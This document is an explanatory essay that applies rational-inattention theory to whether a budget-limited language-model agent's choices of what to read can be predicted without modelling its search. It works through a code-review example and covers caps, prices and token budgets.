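# Can an AI agent's choices of what to observe under a compute or token budget be predicted without modelling how it searches?

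## The question and the concepts it needs

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, search the web, query a database or run a test before it does what a user asked. Each step takes time and money, so the people who deploy agents often set a budget in tool calls, dollars or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An agent on a budget cannot read everything, and what it reads shapes what it then does, so people who rely on it have reason to want to predict what it will choose to read. The direct way to do this is to model how the agent searches, but that is laborious and may have to be redone for each new model.

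Economics seems to offer a way to predict agents' choices without modelling how they search. The theory of rational inattention treats agents as choosing what to learn by weighing how much it would help their decision against the attention it requires. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) traces the theory to work by Christopher Sims in 2003. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) proves that certain predictions about such agents hold whatever method they use to gather information. It is less clear whether predictions this general can be made about what the agents observe as well as what they do.

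### How an agent looks things up

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes a typical arrangement for using tools. The model emits a structured request, ordinary code runs the operation, the result goes back into the conversation, and the model continues. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when something outside the model stops it. The harness is the program that runs the tool calls and can limit or end them.

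In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a model is asked to fix some failing tests. It runs the tests and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, reruns the tests, which pass, and writes a one-line reply. A look-up is one act of observation: reading a document, calling a tool or opening a record. This run contains four look-ups (two test runs and two file reads) and one edit. The search procedure is the rule by which the agent picks its next look-up and decides when to stop. This agent's rule is implicit in the trained model, not written down. With a limit of two tool-using turns, the harness would have ended the run before the edit.

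### A code change to approve or reject

Suppose an agent reviews code and must approve or reject one change. The state is the fact that matters for the decision but is unknown to the agent, which here is whether the change is safe or faulty. The prior is the probability the agent gives each state before it looks at anything. For this change, the prior is 0.6 for safe and 0.4 for faulty. Approving has a payoff of 1 if the change is safe and −3 if it is faulty. Rejecting has a payoff of 0. An agent that looks at nothing should reject, because approving has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Approving is better than rejecting only when the probability that the change is safe exceeds 0.75.

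The agent could read a test log of 4,000 tokens. The log is a signal, meaning an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. It shows "pass" for 80% of safe changes and 20% of faulty ones. The posterior is the probability that the change is safe given the signal, calculated with Bayes' rule. A pass has probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, so the posterior after a pass is 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and the agent approves the change. After a failure, the posterior is 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, and the agent rejects the change.

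The value of information is the expected gain in payoff from deciding after a look-up instead of before it. With the log, the agent approves safe changes with probability 0.48 and faulty ones with probability 0.08, for an expected payoff of 0.48 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.24. Without the log, the expected payoff is 0, so the log's value of information is 0.24.

The agent can also review the change by reading up to two files. File 1 has 1,000 tokens and passes every safe change and half of the faulty ones. If file 1 fails the change, the change is certainly faulty and the agent rejects it at once. Otherwise, the agent opens file 2, which has 2,000 tokens and passes 80% of safe changes and 40% of faulty ones, independently of file 1. The agent approves the change if file 2 also passes it. A safe change is therefore approved with probability 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and a faulty one with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.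 These probabilities are the same as the log's, so the pair of files is also worth 0.24.

Reading only one of the two files has no value, because a pass on either one alone raises the probability of safety from 0.6 to 0.75, which only reaches the break-even point. An agent that evaluated each look-up separately, considering only whether it would improve an immediate decision, would never open either file.

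For an ideal agent, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has read. Actual models sometimes answer worse after a search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored models on the same questions without a web search and with a compulsory one. When the task was to describe 500 people and things taken from real chat logs, searching improved 44% of the answers that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had got wrong or partly wrong unaided, and worsened 32% of its good answers.

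One source is more informative than another, in the sense that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s, if adding noise to the first can produce the second. Blackwell showed that the more informative source is at least as good for any decision. The file pair is more informative than the log, because reporting "pass" after two passes and "fail" otherwise reproduces the log's statistics. Adding noise to the log cannot produce the file pair, because file 1 sometimes establishes for certain that a change is faulty and the log never does. The file pair's advantage does not help an agent that can only approve or reject, but it could matter if the agent could also refer doubtful changes to a human reviewer.

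The cost of information is what the agent gives up to obtain a signal. The standard measure in rational inattention, as Maćkowiak and colleagues describe it, is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin. The expected fall in entropy about the change is 0.27 bits for the log and 0.40 for the file pair. *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) proposes a broad family of measures that includes the entropy cost as a special case. The natural unit for a language model is the token, which reverses the ranking of the two sources, since the log takes 4,000 tokens and the files take 2,600 on average.

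Denti and Ravid assume that a more informative source always costs more, but a more informative file may not take more tokens to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat Sims's example of a prospector who wants to know whether there is oil underground and can only drill a test well, at whatever a well costs. Files are similar in that their sizes are fixed and a long one may contain little information.

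### Three things one might predict

A forecast about the reviewer could cover any of three things. The first is the outcome, meaning the joint distribution of the true state and the action taken. This includes how often the reviewer approves safe changes and how often it approves faulty ones, but not what it looked at. The second is how much the reviewer learns, measured in bits or compared in the Blackwell order. The third is which items the reviewer opens, in what order, and when it stops.

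The table lists four search procedures for the same change. In all four, the agent approves the change only if everything it set out to read has passed.

| Search procedure | Average tokens | Average calls | Approves safe / faulty | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test log | 4,000 | 1 | 80% / 20% | 0.27 |
| File 1, then file 2 after a pass | 2,600 | 1.8 | 80% / 20% | 0.40 |
| File 2, then file 1 after a pass | 2,640 | 1.64 | 80% / 20% | 0.31 |
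| Both files every time | 3,000 | 2 | 80% / 20% | 0.40 |

Swapping the order of the files doesn't affect the outcome, but it changes how much the agent learns, because the agent now stops more often on the less conclusive failure. Reading both files every time uses 400 more tokens on average, and the agent learns nothing more, because a failure on file 1 already settles the question.

Someone who knows the look-ups, the contents of the sources and the rule for approving can work out what the agent learns and how often it approves, but can't work backwards from the approval rates alone, because 80% and 20% fit every row. This may not matter to the owner of the code, who may care only about the outcome. But an accurate forecast of approvals doesn't help a security officer who wants to know whether the agent will open a file of passwords.

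### Caps and prices

A budget can be a cap, which is a hard limit on tokens or calls, or a price, which is a charge for each one used. People often treat the two as the same. Anthropic's *web search tool* lets developers cap the number of searches per request, and Anthropic also charges $10 per 1,000 searches on top of the tokens.

The harness enforces a cap and can stop an agent partway through its task. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a deliberately low cap of ten cents. The harness checks spending only between requests, so it paused the agent at twelve cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written any of the report. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed and finished at $1.83. The agent's own search procedure determined when it finished, but not the earlier pause.

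What counts towards a cap varies as well. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) limits successful tool calls and the tokens that the model writes, so a 4,000-token log counts as one call and almost no tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* also counts what the tools return. In its worked example, an agent with 100,000 tokens writes 5,000, receives 2,800 from a tool, writes 4,000, receives 1,200 and writes a report of 6,000, which leaves 81,000. The code-review example counts only the text the agent reads. Anthropic's task budget is also advisory, since the model sees a countdown but may overrun it. Such a budget is part of the text the model reads rather than a cap or a price, so its effect depends entirely on how the model responds to it.

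Prices raise a similar difficulty, because a charge on the developer's invoice is a price for the agent only if the agent does better by spending less. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) records a cost of a tenth of a cent for each search and page visit, but that cost isn't a price for the agent unless something gives it a reason to keep the total down. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each tool has its own cost per call, and the agent pays from a fixed budget. If the agent gains nothing from leftover money, those costs act only as a cap on its calls, with some calls using up more of the budget than others.

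Training can make the model respond to either form. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares several schemes, including one that cuts the run off at the budget and one that deducts a penalty from the first action onwards. Of these two, only the penalty gives the model a reason to use less when it is well within its budget.

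The best policy also depends on whether calls are priced or capped. Wu and colleagues state it for an agent with many tasks and at most one call for each. If each call has a price, the agent should call the tool whenever the expected gain exceeds that price. If the agent has a cap of K calls, it should use them on the K tasks with the largest positive expected gains. The agent can judge each task by itself under a price, but not under a shared cap, because a call on one task leaves one fewer for the others.

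If the code reviewer had been reading the log and is now capped at 3,500 tokens, the log no longer fits. The two files total at most 3,000 tokens, so the agent switches to them, opening one or both depending on what it finds in the first. Every look-up is different, but the agent still approves 80% of safe changes and 20% of faulty ones. An observer who recorded only states and actions could not detect the cap.

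If the cap is tightened to 2,500 tokens, the outcome does change. Only one file fits, and one file alone is worth nothing, so the agent can do no better than reject everything without reading. A cap on calls instead favours the log. With one call allowed, the agent can read the log but not both files, so an agent that had been reading files would switch to the log, and its approvals would again stay the same.

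Charging the agent for tokens or calls sorts the sources in the same way but leaves all of them available. At 0.05 payoff units per 1,000 tokens, the log nets 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 and the file pair nets 0.24 − 0.13 = 0.11, so the agent reads the files. At 0.10 per call with no charge for tokens, the log nets 0.14 and the file pair 0.06, so it reads the log. At 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, both would net less than zero, so the agent rejects without reading either.

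That last result looks just like the effect of the 2,500-token cap. Denti and Ravid point out that, in general, behaviour cannot distinguish a source that is unavailable from one whose charge is too high. But the cap and the charge have different effects when the stakes change. If all the payoffs double, the file pair is worth 0.48 against a token charge of 0.26, so the agent facing the charge starts reading again, while the capped agent behaves as before.

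The same two versions appear in economics. Sims's 2003 model set a hard limit on the information an agent could process, while much later work subtracts a penalty for information from the payoff instead. *Constrained versus Unconstrained Rational Inattention* (Azrieli, 2021) shows that changes in the prior or the payoffs lead to opposite conclusions in the two versions. Both versions measure information in bits, but the file pair delivers more bits than the log for fewer tokens, so their results do not carry over directly to an agent whose budget is in tokens.

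## What the rational inattention theorem proves, and what it leaves open

The code reviewer approved the same shares of safe and faulty changes whether it read the test log or the two files, so an analyst could have predicted its approvals without knowing which it would read. That result depended on the numbers in the example. Denti and Ravid work out how far choices can be predicted in general when the analyst knows the stakes of a decision but nothing about which sources an agent can use or how much of its budget each would take.

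Researchers usually apply rational inattention by assuming a cost of information, most often the entropy cost, and computing what the agent would learn and do. Denti and Ravid object that real costs depend on time, effort and mental resources, which are hard to measure, and that laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh have produced evidence against the entropy cost. They therefore hold the decision fixed and call a prediction robust if it holds for every information technology that counts as rational inattention.

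The paper now has a new title, *Robust Predictions in Information Acquisition Games*, and a different emphasis. On his personal web page, Denti dates the current version to April 2025 and lists it as under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the abstract of a talk under the new title, Ravid describes obedience as "the only robust behavioral prediction" and treats separation as a further restriction that applies only to flexible technologies. The 2023 version began with flexible technologies and left other technologies to an appendix. The new order suits language-model agents better, because files and tool calls are mostly not flexible.

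### The game and the information technology

The analysis starts from a base game with a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and an unknown state θ. The prior π gives every state a positive probability. A payoff function u gives each player a number for every combination of actions and state. The code review is a base game with one player, two actions and two states.

An information technology lists the experiments open to each player and the cost of each one. An experiment specifies how likely each signal is in each state. Reading the log is one experiment, and reading file 1 and then, if that shows a pass, file 2 is another. A search that adapts to what it finds still counts as one experiment, because its rule determines in advance how likely each final body of evidence is in each state. The theorem can therefore cover every search procedure at once, but the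 analysis doesn't represent the order of the look-ups. Signals may also depend on a variable, z, that affects nobody's payoff, so two players' information can contain the same errors, as when they read newspapers with a similar slant.

Each player picks an experiment without seeing the state, and the other players don't see which one it picked. The player then observes a signal in private and acts. In equilibrium, no player could raise its expected payoff, net of the cost of information, by changing its experiment, how it acts on the signal, or both. With one player, an equilibrium is a combination of experiment and response to the signal that maximises this net payoff.

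Every technology lets a player acquire no information at no cost. A technology represents rational inattention if it is also flexible and if any strictly less informative experiment costs strictly less. If the reviewer can get the log, flexibility means that it can also get a blurred copy in which some of the results are wrong, and the condition on costs means that the blurred copy costs less. A player can therefore always reduce its costs by not learning what it would not use.

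### Obedience and separation

Obedience requires each action to be a best choice given what the taking of that action reveals. For one agent, this means that for every pair of actions a and b,

Σ_θ [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] p(a, θ) ≥ 0,

where p(a, θ) is the probability that the state is θ and the agent takes action a. With several players, the sum also runs over what the others do. One can picture a mediator who knows the state and recommends an action to each player in private. The outcome is obedient if nobody gains by doing b whenever the mediator recommends a.

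An obedient outcome is called a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proved that these are exactly the outcomes that can arise when players start with some fixed information, whatever that information is (recounted in Denti 2023, *Unrestricted information acquisition*). Letting players choose their information cannot add any outcomes, because an agent that spends resources to learn something has the same beliefs and best actions afterward as an agent that was given the same information.

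Let x be the share of safe changes the reviewer approves and y the share of faulty ones. Approved safe changes make up 0.6x of all changes and are worth 1 each, while approved faulty ones make up 0.4y and are worth −3 each. Approving is at least as good as rejecting when 0.6x − 1.2y ≥ 0, or y ≤ x/2. The corresponding condition for rejections is y ≤ (1 + x)/2, which holds automatically when y ≤ x/2. Obedience therefore requires only that the reviewer's approval rate for safe changes be at least twice its rate for faulty ones.

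The allowed values of x and y form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), which covers a quarter of the square of all possible values. This rules out, for example, a reviewer that approves 90% of safe changes and 50% of faulty ones. No collection of documents, however the agent searched it, could make that behaviour optimal. But the triangle still contains a reviewer that never approves anything, one that never makes a mistake, and many others in between.

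Separation concerns information that an agent would buy and not use. Write p(· | a) for the belief about the state that goes with action a, and BR(a) for the set of best actions at that belief. For any two actions a and b that the agent sometimes takes,

if p(· | a) ≠ p(· | b), then BR(a) and BR(b) have no action in common.

Suppose instead that some action c were best at both beliefs. The agent could take c in both cases and skip the information that tells them apart. It would do equally well and use fewer resources, so the original plan was not optimal.

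In the code review, separation removes only the edge of the triangle where y = x/2. On that edge, an approved change is safe with probability exactly 0.75, so rejecting it would be just as good. Rejected changes are less likely to be safe, so rejecting them is best, and the agent could do equally well by rejecting everything unread. The corner x = 0 remains because an agent that never approves takes only one action, which leaves nothing to separate.

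Reading file 1 alone and approving after a pass gives the point (1, 0.5), and reading file 2 alone gives (0.8, 0.4). Both points lie on the edge, so an agent might read just one of the files if reading were free, but not if it had any positive cost.

### What Theorem 1 establishes

The theorem covers net payoffs as well as behaviour. An outcome's gross value to a player is the expected payoff before paying for information. Its uninformed value is the most that the player could expect by choosing one action without looking, while the others go on behaving as they do in that outcome. Denti and Ravid prove that some rational-inattention technology produces a given outcome and given net payoffs in equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

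- the outcome is obedient and separated;
- each player's net payoff is at least the uninformed value and strictly below the gross value, or equals both where the two coincide.

A player can always decline to look, so its net payoff can't fall below the uninformed value. The cost of information is never negative, so the net payoff can't exceed the gross value. The net payoff can equal the gross value only if the player can act as it does without information, because every informative experiment has a positive cost.

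For a reviewer that approves 80% of safe changes and 20% of faulty ones, the uninformed value is 0 and the gross value is 0.24, so the net payoff can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 0.24. At 0.05 payoff units per 1,000 tokens, the net payoff was 0.04 using the log and 0.11 using the files. Both fall in this range, and the approval rates don't favour either one.

The same bounds limit how much the agent reads. Its spending on information equals its gross value minus its net payoff, and here that difference is at most 0.24. At a price of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a reviewer with these approval rates can therefore read at most 4,800 tokens per change on average, if it weighs the price correctly. Even a reviewer that never made a mistake would have a gross value of only 0.6, so no optimal search at this price averages more than 12,000 tokens. These predictions about look-ups need no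 model of the search, but they limit only the total and depend on a price. A reviewer under a cap gains nothing by reading less than the cap allows, so the bounds on payoffs don't further limit how much it reads.

The converse of the theorem, that every outcome meeting the conditions can occur, is easier to over-interpret. It guarantees that some technology would lead an optimal agent to each such outcome, but not that this reviewer, with one log and two files, can get there. The proof works backwards from the outcome. To produce approval rates of 80% and 20%, one can construct a source that gives only a recommendation and recommends approval at exactly those rates. The agent may use that source or any noisier version of it, and the deduction from the agent's payoff for each version is set so that the agent prefers the original.

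### Why separation usually adds nothing

Theorem 2 shows that, for generic payoffs, the separated outcomes are dense among the obedient ones, so every obedient outcome has separated outcomes arbitrarily close to it. In the code review, separation rules out an edge of the obedient set, but every point on that edge has permitted points right beside it. No finite number of observed approvals would be enough to distinguish the edge from those permitted points.

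With a single agent, the proof relies on small changes being enough to break ties. For generic payoffs, every action that can appear in an obedient outcome is the only best action at some belief, so there is an outcome in which each of these actions is strictly best whenever the agent takes it. For the reviewer, approving all safe changes and no faulty ones is such an outcome. Mixing a little of this outcome into any other obedient outcome makes every action strictly best when taken, so the mixture is separated. Giving it a weight of 1% moves the edge point (0.8, 0.4) to (0.802, 0.396), just inside the triangle.

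Similar mixing sometimes works with two players. In an example from Denti and Ravid, each player gets 1 if their two choices match and −1 if they differ. Suppose both choose the first option with probability 1/2, and each of the other three combinations has probability 1/6. A player who chooses the first option should expect a match with probability 3/4. A player who chooses the second should expect a match with probability 1/2 and would do equally well with the first. The first option is therefore a best choice at both beliefs, so the outcome isn't separated. But the players could also coordinate perfectly, half the time on each option, and then each choice is strictly best. Mixing a little of this perfect coordination into the original outcome breaks the tie.

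In other games no such mixture exists. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only obedient outcome has both players randomising and indifferent, and this stays true after any small change in the payoffs, so the general proof needs another method. Denti and Ravid first show that a small change in the payoffs can make any obedient outcome separated. They then show that, for generic payoffs, the set of separated outcomes and their limits varies continuously as the payoffs change. An outcome that is a limit of separated outcomes in neighbouring games must therefore be a limit of separated outcomes in the game itself. The continuity holds because polynomial equations and inequalities describe the set, and by a result in algebraic geometry such sets can jump only at a negligible collection of payoffs.

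A two-player game from their online appendix belongs to that negligible collection. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 8 | 3, 7 | 2, 6 |
| **B** | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **C** | 6, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

There is no unknown state here, so each player can learn only what the other is about to do. In every obedient outcome, both players choose A with some probability t, and otherwise each tosses a separate coin to choose between B and C. To do this, they need a shared signal of which case they are in.

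When t = 1/2, a player who follows the signal expects 8 half the time and 2.5 the other half, or 5.25 overall. A player who ignores it and always chooses A also expects 5.25, because A earns 2.5 against an even mixture of B and C, so no player would give up any payoff to get the signal. The same tie appears for every t between 0 and 1, so separation removes all of these outcomes and leaves only those at t = 0 and t = 1.

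If each player earns 0.01 less from choosing A against B or C, always choosing A yields 5.245. Following the signal still yields 5.25, so the players will acquire the signal if doing so reduces their payoffs by a small enough amount. Every mixture is then separated again. If each player instead earns 0.01 more, A is strictly better than B or C whenever the signal points away from A. Adding up the obedience conditions then rules out every outcome except both players choosing A. After either change, separation rules out none of the original mixtures that obedience allows.

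Denti and Ravid prove that the separated outcomes are either dense among the obedient ones or nowhere dense, meaning that they fill no region. Ravid's web page *Working Papers* describes the restrictions in the current version as "either highly stringent or virtually negligible" and links the stringent ones to structured settings with "global indifferences". Which case holds depends on whether two actions can go with different beliefs even though some single action would always have done as well as either. In the game above, A is such an action for B and C.

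### Restrictions on behaviour and limits on tokens

According to the 2023 abstract, the additional constraints "generically do not bind". These constraints restrict which outcomes can occur. A token cap is instead part of the information technology, and it can bind arbitrarily tightly. For example, the cap of 2,500 tokens moved the reviewer from one permitted point of the triangle, (0.8, 0.2), to another, (0, 0). Obedience holds before and after the cap, so it can't be used to predict the move.

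The word "robust" can also mislead, because the prediction that holds for every technology is a set of outcomes, and an accurate statement about a set may be of little help to someone who wants a forecast. Denti and Ravid conclude that, in generic settings, the economic environment places no restriction on the types of information that agents may acquire. Someone who wants to explain or predict what agents learn has to add assumptions about the technology, or work in a setting with enough built-in structure for separation to bind.

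That conclusion follows because the proof uses the agent's action to stand in for everything it saw. The proof doesn't distinguish between two searches that lead to the same actions in the same states, so the theorem can't restrict which items the agent opened, in what order, or when it stopped. For generic payoffs, you can't even tell from approvals whether the reviewer chose what to read or a developer pasted a fixed set of documents into its instructions.

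A specific cost function narrows the set a great deal. With the entropy cost, as Denti explains, a single agent follows a logit rule due to Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. If q is the share of all changes that the reviewer approves and λ is the price of information, it approves a change in state θ with probability

q e^(u/λ) / (q e^(u/λ) + 1 − q),

where u is the payoff from approving in that state. At λ = 1, or about 0.69 payoff units per bit, the reviewer approves 64% of safe changes and 3% of faulty ones. Halving the price moves it to 90% and 0.3%. Each price gives one point, and the points trace a curve through the triangle. No price gives 80% and 20%, so those approval rates would refute the entropy cost while remaining consistent with Denti and Ravid's theorem.

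This sharpening is not specific to entropy. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, by Elliot Lipnowski and Ravid, as summarised in *Working Papers*, finds that for most payoff functions, knowing both the payoffs and the information costs yields a unique prediction of behaviour. Knowing the costs without restricting the payoffs yields no testable prediction. Even the unique prediction is only about the outcome, and predicting look-ups requires further assumptions, including some about sequential search.

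### The same behaviour with different payoffs

Theorem 3 concerns welfare, where it matters whether information is free or costly. For a single agent with generic payoffs, the range of possible payoffs is the same in both cases, leaving aside its endpoints. The reviewer's net payoff, for example, can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6 in either case. With several players, costly information can lead to worse results than any free information would, because one player's best uninformed choice depends on what the others do.

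Denti and Ravid illustrate this with investors who decide whether to speculate against a weak financial institution. Suppose there are ten investors and speculating costs 0.3. The institution fails if enough of them speculate, and the number needed might be three or six, depending on its strength. If it fails, each speculator gains 1 before the cost, and each investor who stayed out loses 0.5. Consider an outcome in which all ten speculate together with probability 0.2, whatever the institution's strength, and otherwise none do.

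If the signal that coordinates them is free, each investor expects 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, for a total of 1.4. Now suppose the signal costs so much that each investor would be equally happy without it. Without the signal, an investor expects −0.1 whether they never speculate (−0.5 × 0.2) or always speculate, so the total falls to −1, even though the attacks are identical in the two cases.

A total of −1 is also the worst that rational inattention allows in this game, however strong the institution is. A planner who guards against the worst case therefore has no reason to spend money on strengthening the institution if she believes that investors are rationally inattentive, but she may have one if she takes their information as given. In the newer version, Ravid reports more generally that whenever the two ranges of welfare differ, the difference matters to some social planner.

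### Payoffs with built-in ties and sources of fixed size

Theorem 2 applies when every entry in the payoff table could have been slightly different, which is not the case in many real settings. Denti and Ravid name auctions and oligopolies as exceptions. In an auction, every losing bid typically earns zero, and a small change that broke all those ties would make it a different game. Denti and Ravid also exclude games in which a single "action" is a plan for moves over time, because two plans that differ only in a situation that never arises must have equal payoffs.

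Work by language-model agents often has both features. An agent that fixes a bug makes a series of edits, and if a test suite grades the result as pass or fail, every patch that passes earns the same reward. Separation may not be harmless in such cases. Suppose a reviewer can approve a change by merging its edits either one at a time or all together, and the owner doesn't care which. Separation then rules out merging them one at a time when the reviewer is 80% sure that the change is safe and all together when it is 95% sure, because telling these two cases apart would take information that is worth nothing to the reviewer.

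A real agent might well do this, however, because the argument assumes that it could have gathered less information using less of its budget, which may not be possible. The test log may show how comfortably the tests passed as well as whether they passed. An agent that wants to know only whether they passed still has to read the whole file, and may then let the extra detail influence how it merges.

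Denti and Ravid's online appendix gives a weaker version of the theorem for technologies that are not flexible. The outcome must be obedient but need not be separated, and the net payoff can be anything from the uninformed value up to and including the gross value. Flexibility alone does not restore separation, because the weaker version still applies if noisier information never costs more than better information but sometimes costs the same. A flat fee per tool call can have this effect, since an agent that uses only part of the result pays the same as one that uses all of it.

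### What the agent has to be like

Obedience may be the only robust prediction about behaviour, but it depends on assumptions about the agent that are less obviously true of a trained model than of the theorem's ideal players.

The agent must start from the correct prior and share the analyst's payoffs. If it believes that 80% of changes are safe when only 60% are, approving without reading appears to be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and it approves everything. An agent with the correct prior also approves everything if training has led it to count a faulty approval as a loss of 1 when the owner counts it as a loss of 3, because approving without reading then appears to be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both agents are at the point (1, 1), far outside the triangle, so the analyst can tell from their approvals that some premise has failed, but not which one.

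The agent must also understand how reliable its sources are. Denti notes that the framework gives all players a common prior over signals as well as states, and that people often disagree about the quality of sources such as newspapers. Suppose 80% of safe changes and 50% of faulty ones carry an author's note saying "all tests pass". A reviewer that takes the note at face value approves changes at those rates, which lie outside the triangle.

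The agent must then choose the best action given its beliefs, but aggregate data can hide violations of this condition. A reviewer that reads the log and approves every change that passes should reject every change that fails. If it approved two in seven of the failures anyway, its overall rates would be about 86% and 43%, exactly on the edge of the triangle. If it made this mistake less often, its rates would fall inside the triangle. To someone who recorded only states and actions, the reviewer would look optimal even though it regularly ignored what it had read.

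The theorem applies only if looking something up does nothing except inform the agent. Running a test can alter a database, and opening a confidential record can trigger an alert, so a look-up can change the situation the agent is trying to learn about. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem, in which web searches made some good answers worse. It also matters whether others know about the look-up, because the theorem assumes that players gather information covertly. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) studies agents who can publicly refuse to view their signals. Such a refusal may change how others behave, so an agent can gain by staying ignorant. Taneva and Wiseman show that a designer who overlooks this may get results far from the intended ones, even when trying to help the agents. They replace Bayes correlated equilibrium with a version that allows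 for refusal.

Obedience doesn't restrict how the agent searches. A reviewer that opens irrelevant files, repeats look-ups or stops too early still satisfies it, provided that it draws the right conclusions from what it read. The ceiling on tokens requires a stronger assumption, that the agent doesn't spend more on information than the information is worth. A reviewer that reads 20,000 tokens per change at 0.05 per 1,000, and approves 80% and 20%, has a net payoff of 0.24 − 1 = −0.76, when rejecting everything unread would have given it 0.

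The separation prediction requires that the agent choose its information optimally, that it can choose any noisier version of each source, and that more informative sources use strictly more resources. An agent that reads whole documents for a fixed amount of compute or tokens doesn't have these options, so only the obedience prediction still applies to it.

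## What theory needs in order to predict the look-ups themselves

Obedience allows a triangle of possible approval rates for the code reviewer and does not restrict which files it opens. To narrow either prediction, an analyst has to assume more about what the agent can learn and about the cost of information. Economists usually add a formula for that cost. The formula can narrow the forecast to a single pair of approval rates, but it helps little in predicting which file the agent opens first. To predict that, the analyst also needs a list of the files and the rules for how the agent may go through them.

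### From a cost function to a choice

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the logit rule that yielded one pair of approval rates for the reviewer at each price of information. Their agent can ask any question about the state, at a cost proportional to the expected fall in entropy. The agent never acquires information it won't use, so it holds the same belief whenever it takes a given action. The analyst can therefore calculate the cost of information from states and actions alone.

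Let p(θ) be the probability that the reviewer approves a change in state θ, u(θ) the payoff from approving it, and q the share of all changes that the reviewer approves. The reviewer maximises the average over the two states of

u(θ) p(θ) − λ [ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q) + (1 − p(θ)) ln((1 − p(θ))/(1 − q)) ].

The term in square brackets is zero if p(θ) equals q and grows as the two move apart. Its average is the expected fall in entropy. A small increase in p(θ) raises the payoff in proportion to u(θ), and raises the cost in proportion to λ times the gap between the log odds of p(θ) and those of q. (It also shifts q, but this has no first-order effect on the cost.) At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal, so

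ln[p(θ)/(1 − p(θ))] = ln[q/(1 − q)] + u(θ)/λ.

The log odds of approval are thus a baseline that is the same in every state plus the payoff divided by λ, the penalty on information. Solving for p(θ) gives the logit rule. The baseline isn't a free parameter, because q has to equal the average of the approval rates it generates. At λ = 1 the best such q is about 0.40, which gives the earlier rates of 64% for safe changes and 3% for faulty ones. If the agent has a hard limit on bits instead of a penalty, the same formula holds with λ replaced by the value to the agent of one more bit.

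The rule also fixes the beliefs at which the agent acts. At λ = 1, the reviewer approves a change when it puts the probability that the change is safe at 0.97 and rejects it when it puts that probability at 0.36. These probabilities depend on the payoffs and λ but not on the prior. If only half of changes were safe, the reviewer would approve 24% of all changes instead of 40%, but it would still act at the same two beliefs. Maćkowiak and colleagues list this as a general feature of such models for small changes in the prior.

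The reviewer therefore looks at nothing when its prior probability that a change is safe is outside the range from 0.36 to 0.97. It should approve changes without reading them if the author's work is safe 98% of the time, and reject them unread if it is safe 30% of the time. This rule predicts only whether the reviewer looks at all.

The theory can predict what an agent will try to learn without predicting which item it will look at. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveller can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. The speed of the train is known, but each bus may be fast or slow. If the traveller knows that exactly one bus is fast and that the train is worse than the fast bus, the theory predicts that the traveller will try to find out which bus is fast. But either bus's timetable would answer that question, and the theory doesn't predict which one the traveller will open first.

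### What the cost reveals without the payoffs

The reviewer's forecast used its payoffs as well as its information costs. An analyst may know roughly what tokens cost without knowing how bad the trained agent considers a faulty approval. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that the cost alone rules out almost nothing within a single menu (a fixed set of actions). Every outcome the agent could reach at finite cost has another outcome arbitrarily close to it that is optimal for some payoffs.

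One can picture the minimum resources needed for each outcome as a convex bowl, and a set of payoffs as a tilted plane. An outcome is optimal for those payoffs if the plane touches the bowl from below at that point. Almost every point on a convex bowl has such a plane, so almost every outcome is optimal for some set of payoffs.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that the result can hold even when the payoffs don't leave the agent indifferent among its actions. Indifference is unavoidable in some cases, such as when information is free and the agent sometimes takes every action in every state. The result holds without indifference if more information always costs strictly more, there are at least as many states as actions, and the reachable outcomes fill a region instead of lying on a thin surface.

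Assuming a particular information cost becomes much more useful when the agent faces several menus. Suppose it must apply one of three patches, and exactly one, equally likely to be any of the three, is broken. It applies the broken patch with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 2/5. From this two-to-one ratio, an analyst who assumes the entropy cost can infer that the agent values a working patch λ ln 2 more than a broken one.

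If someone withdraws patch 3 and patch 1 is broken, the agent should apply patch 1 with probability 1/3 and patch 2 with probability 2/3. If patch 3 was the broken one, the agent should apply each of the other two half the time. These probabilities come from an abstract example in Lipnowski and Ravid, and they depend on the form of the cost. If the cost were the square of the fall in entropy, the agent would favour the working patch by more than two to one, because having less to learn about two patches would lower its marginal cost of learning. Observing a ratio of exactly two to one would refute the squared cost.

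Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, for many cost functions, most choices from one menu determine the agent's choices from every smaller menu. They also derive a test that needs no information about the payoffs. It uses the choices from each menu to infer differences in payoff between actions, then checks that these differences sum to zero around any loop of menus and actions, as voltages do around a circuit.

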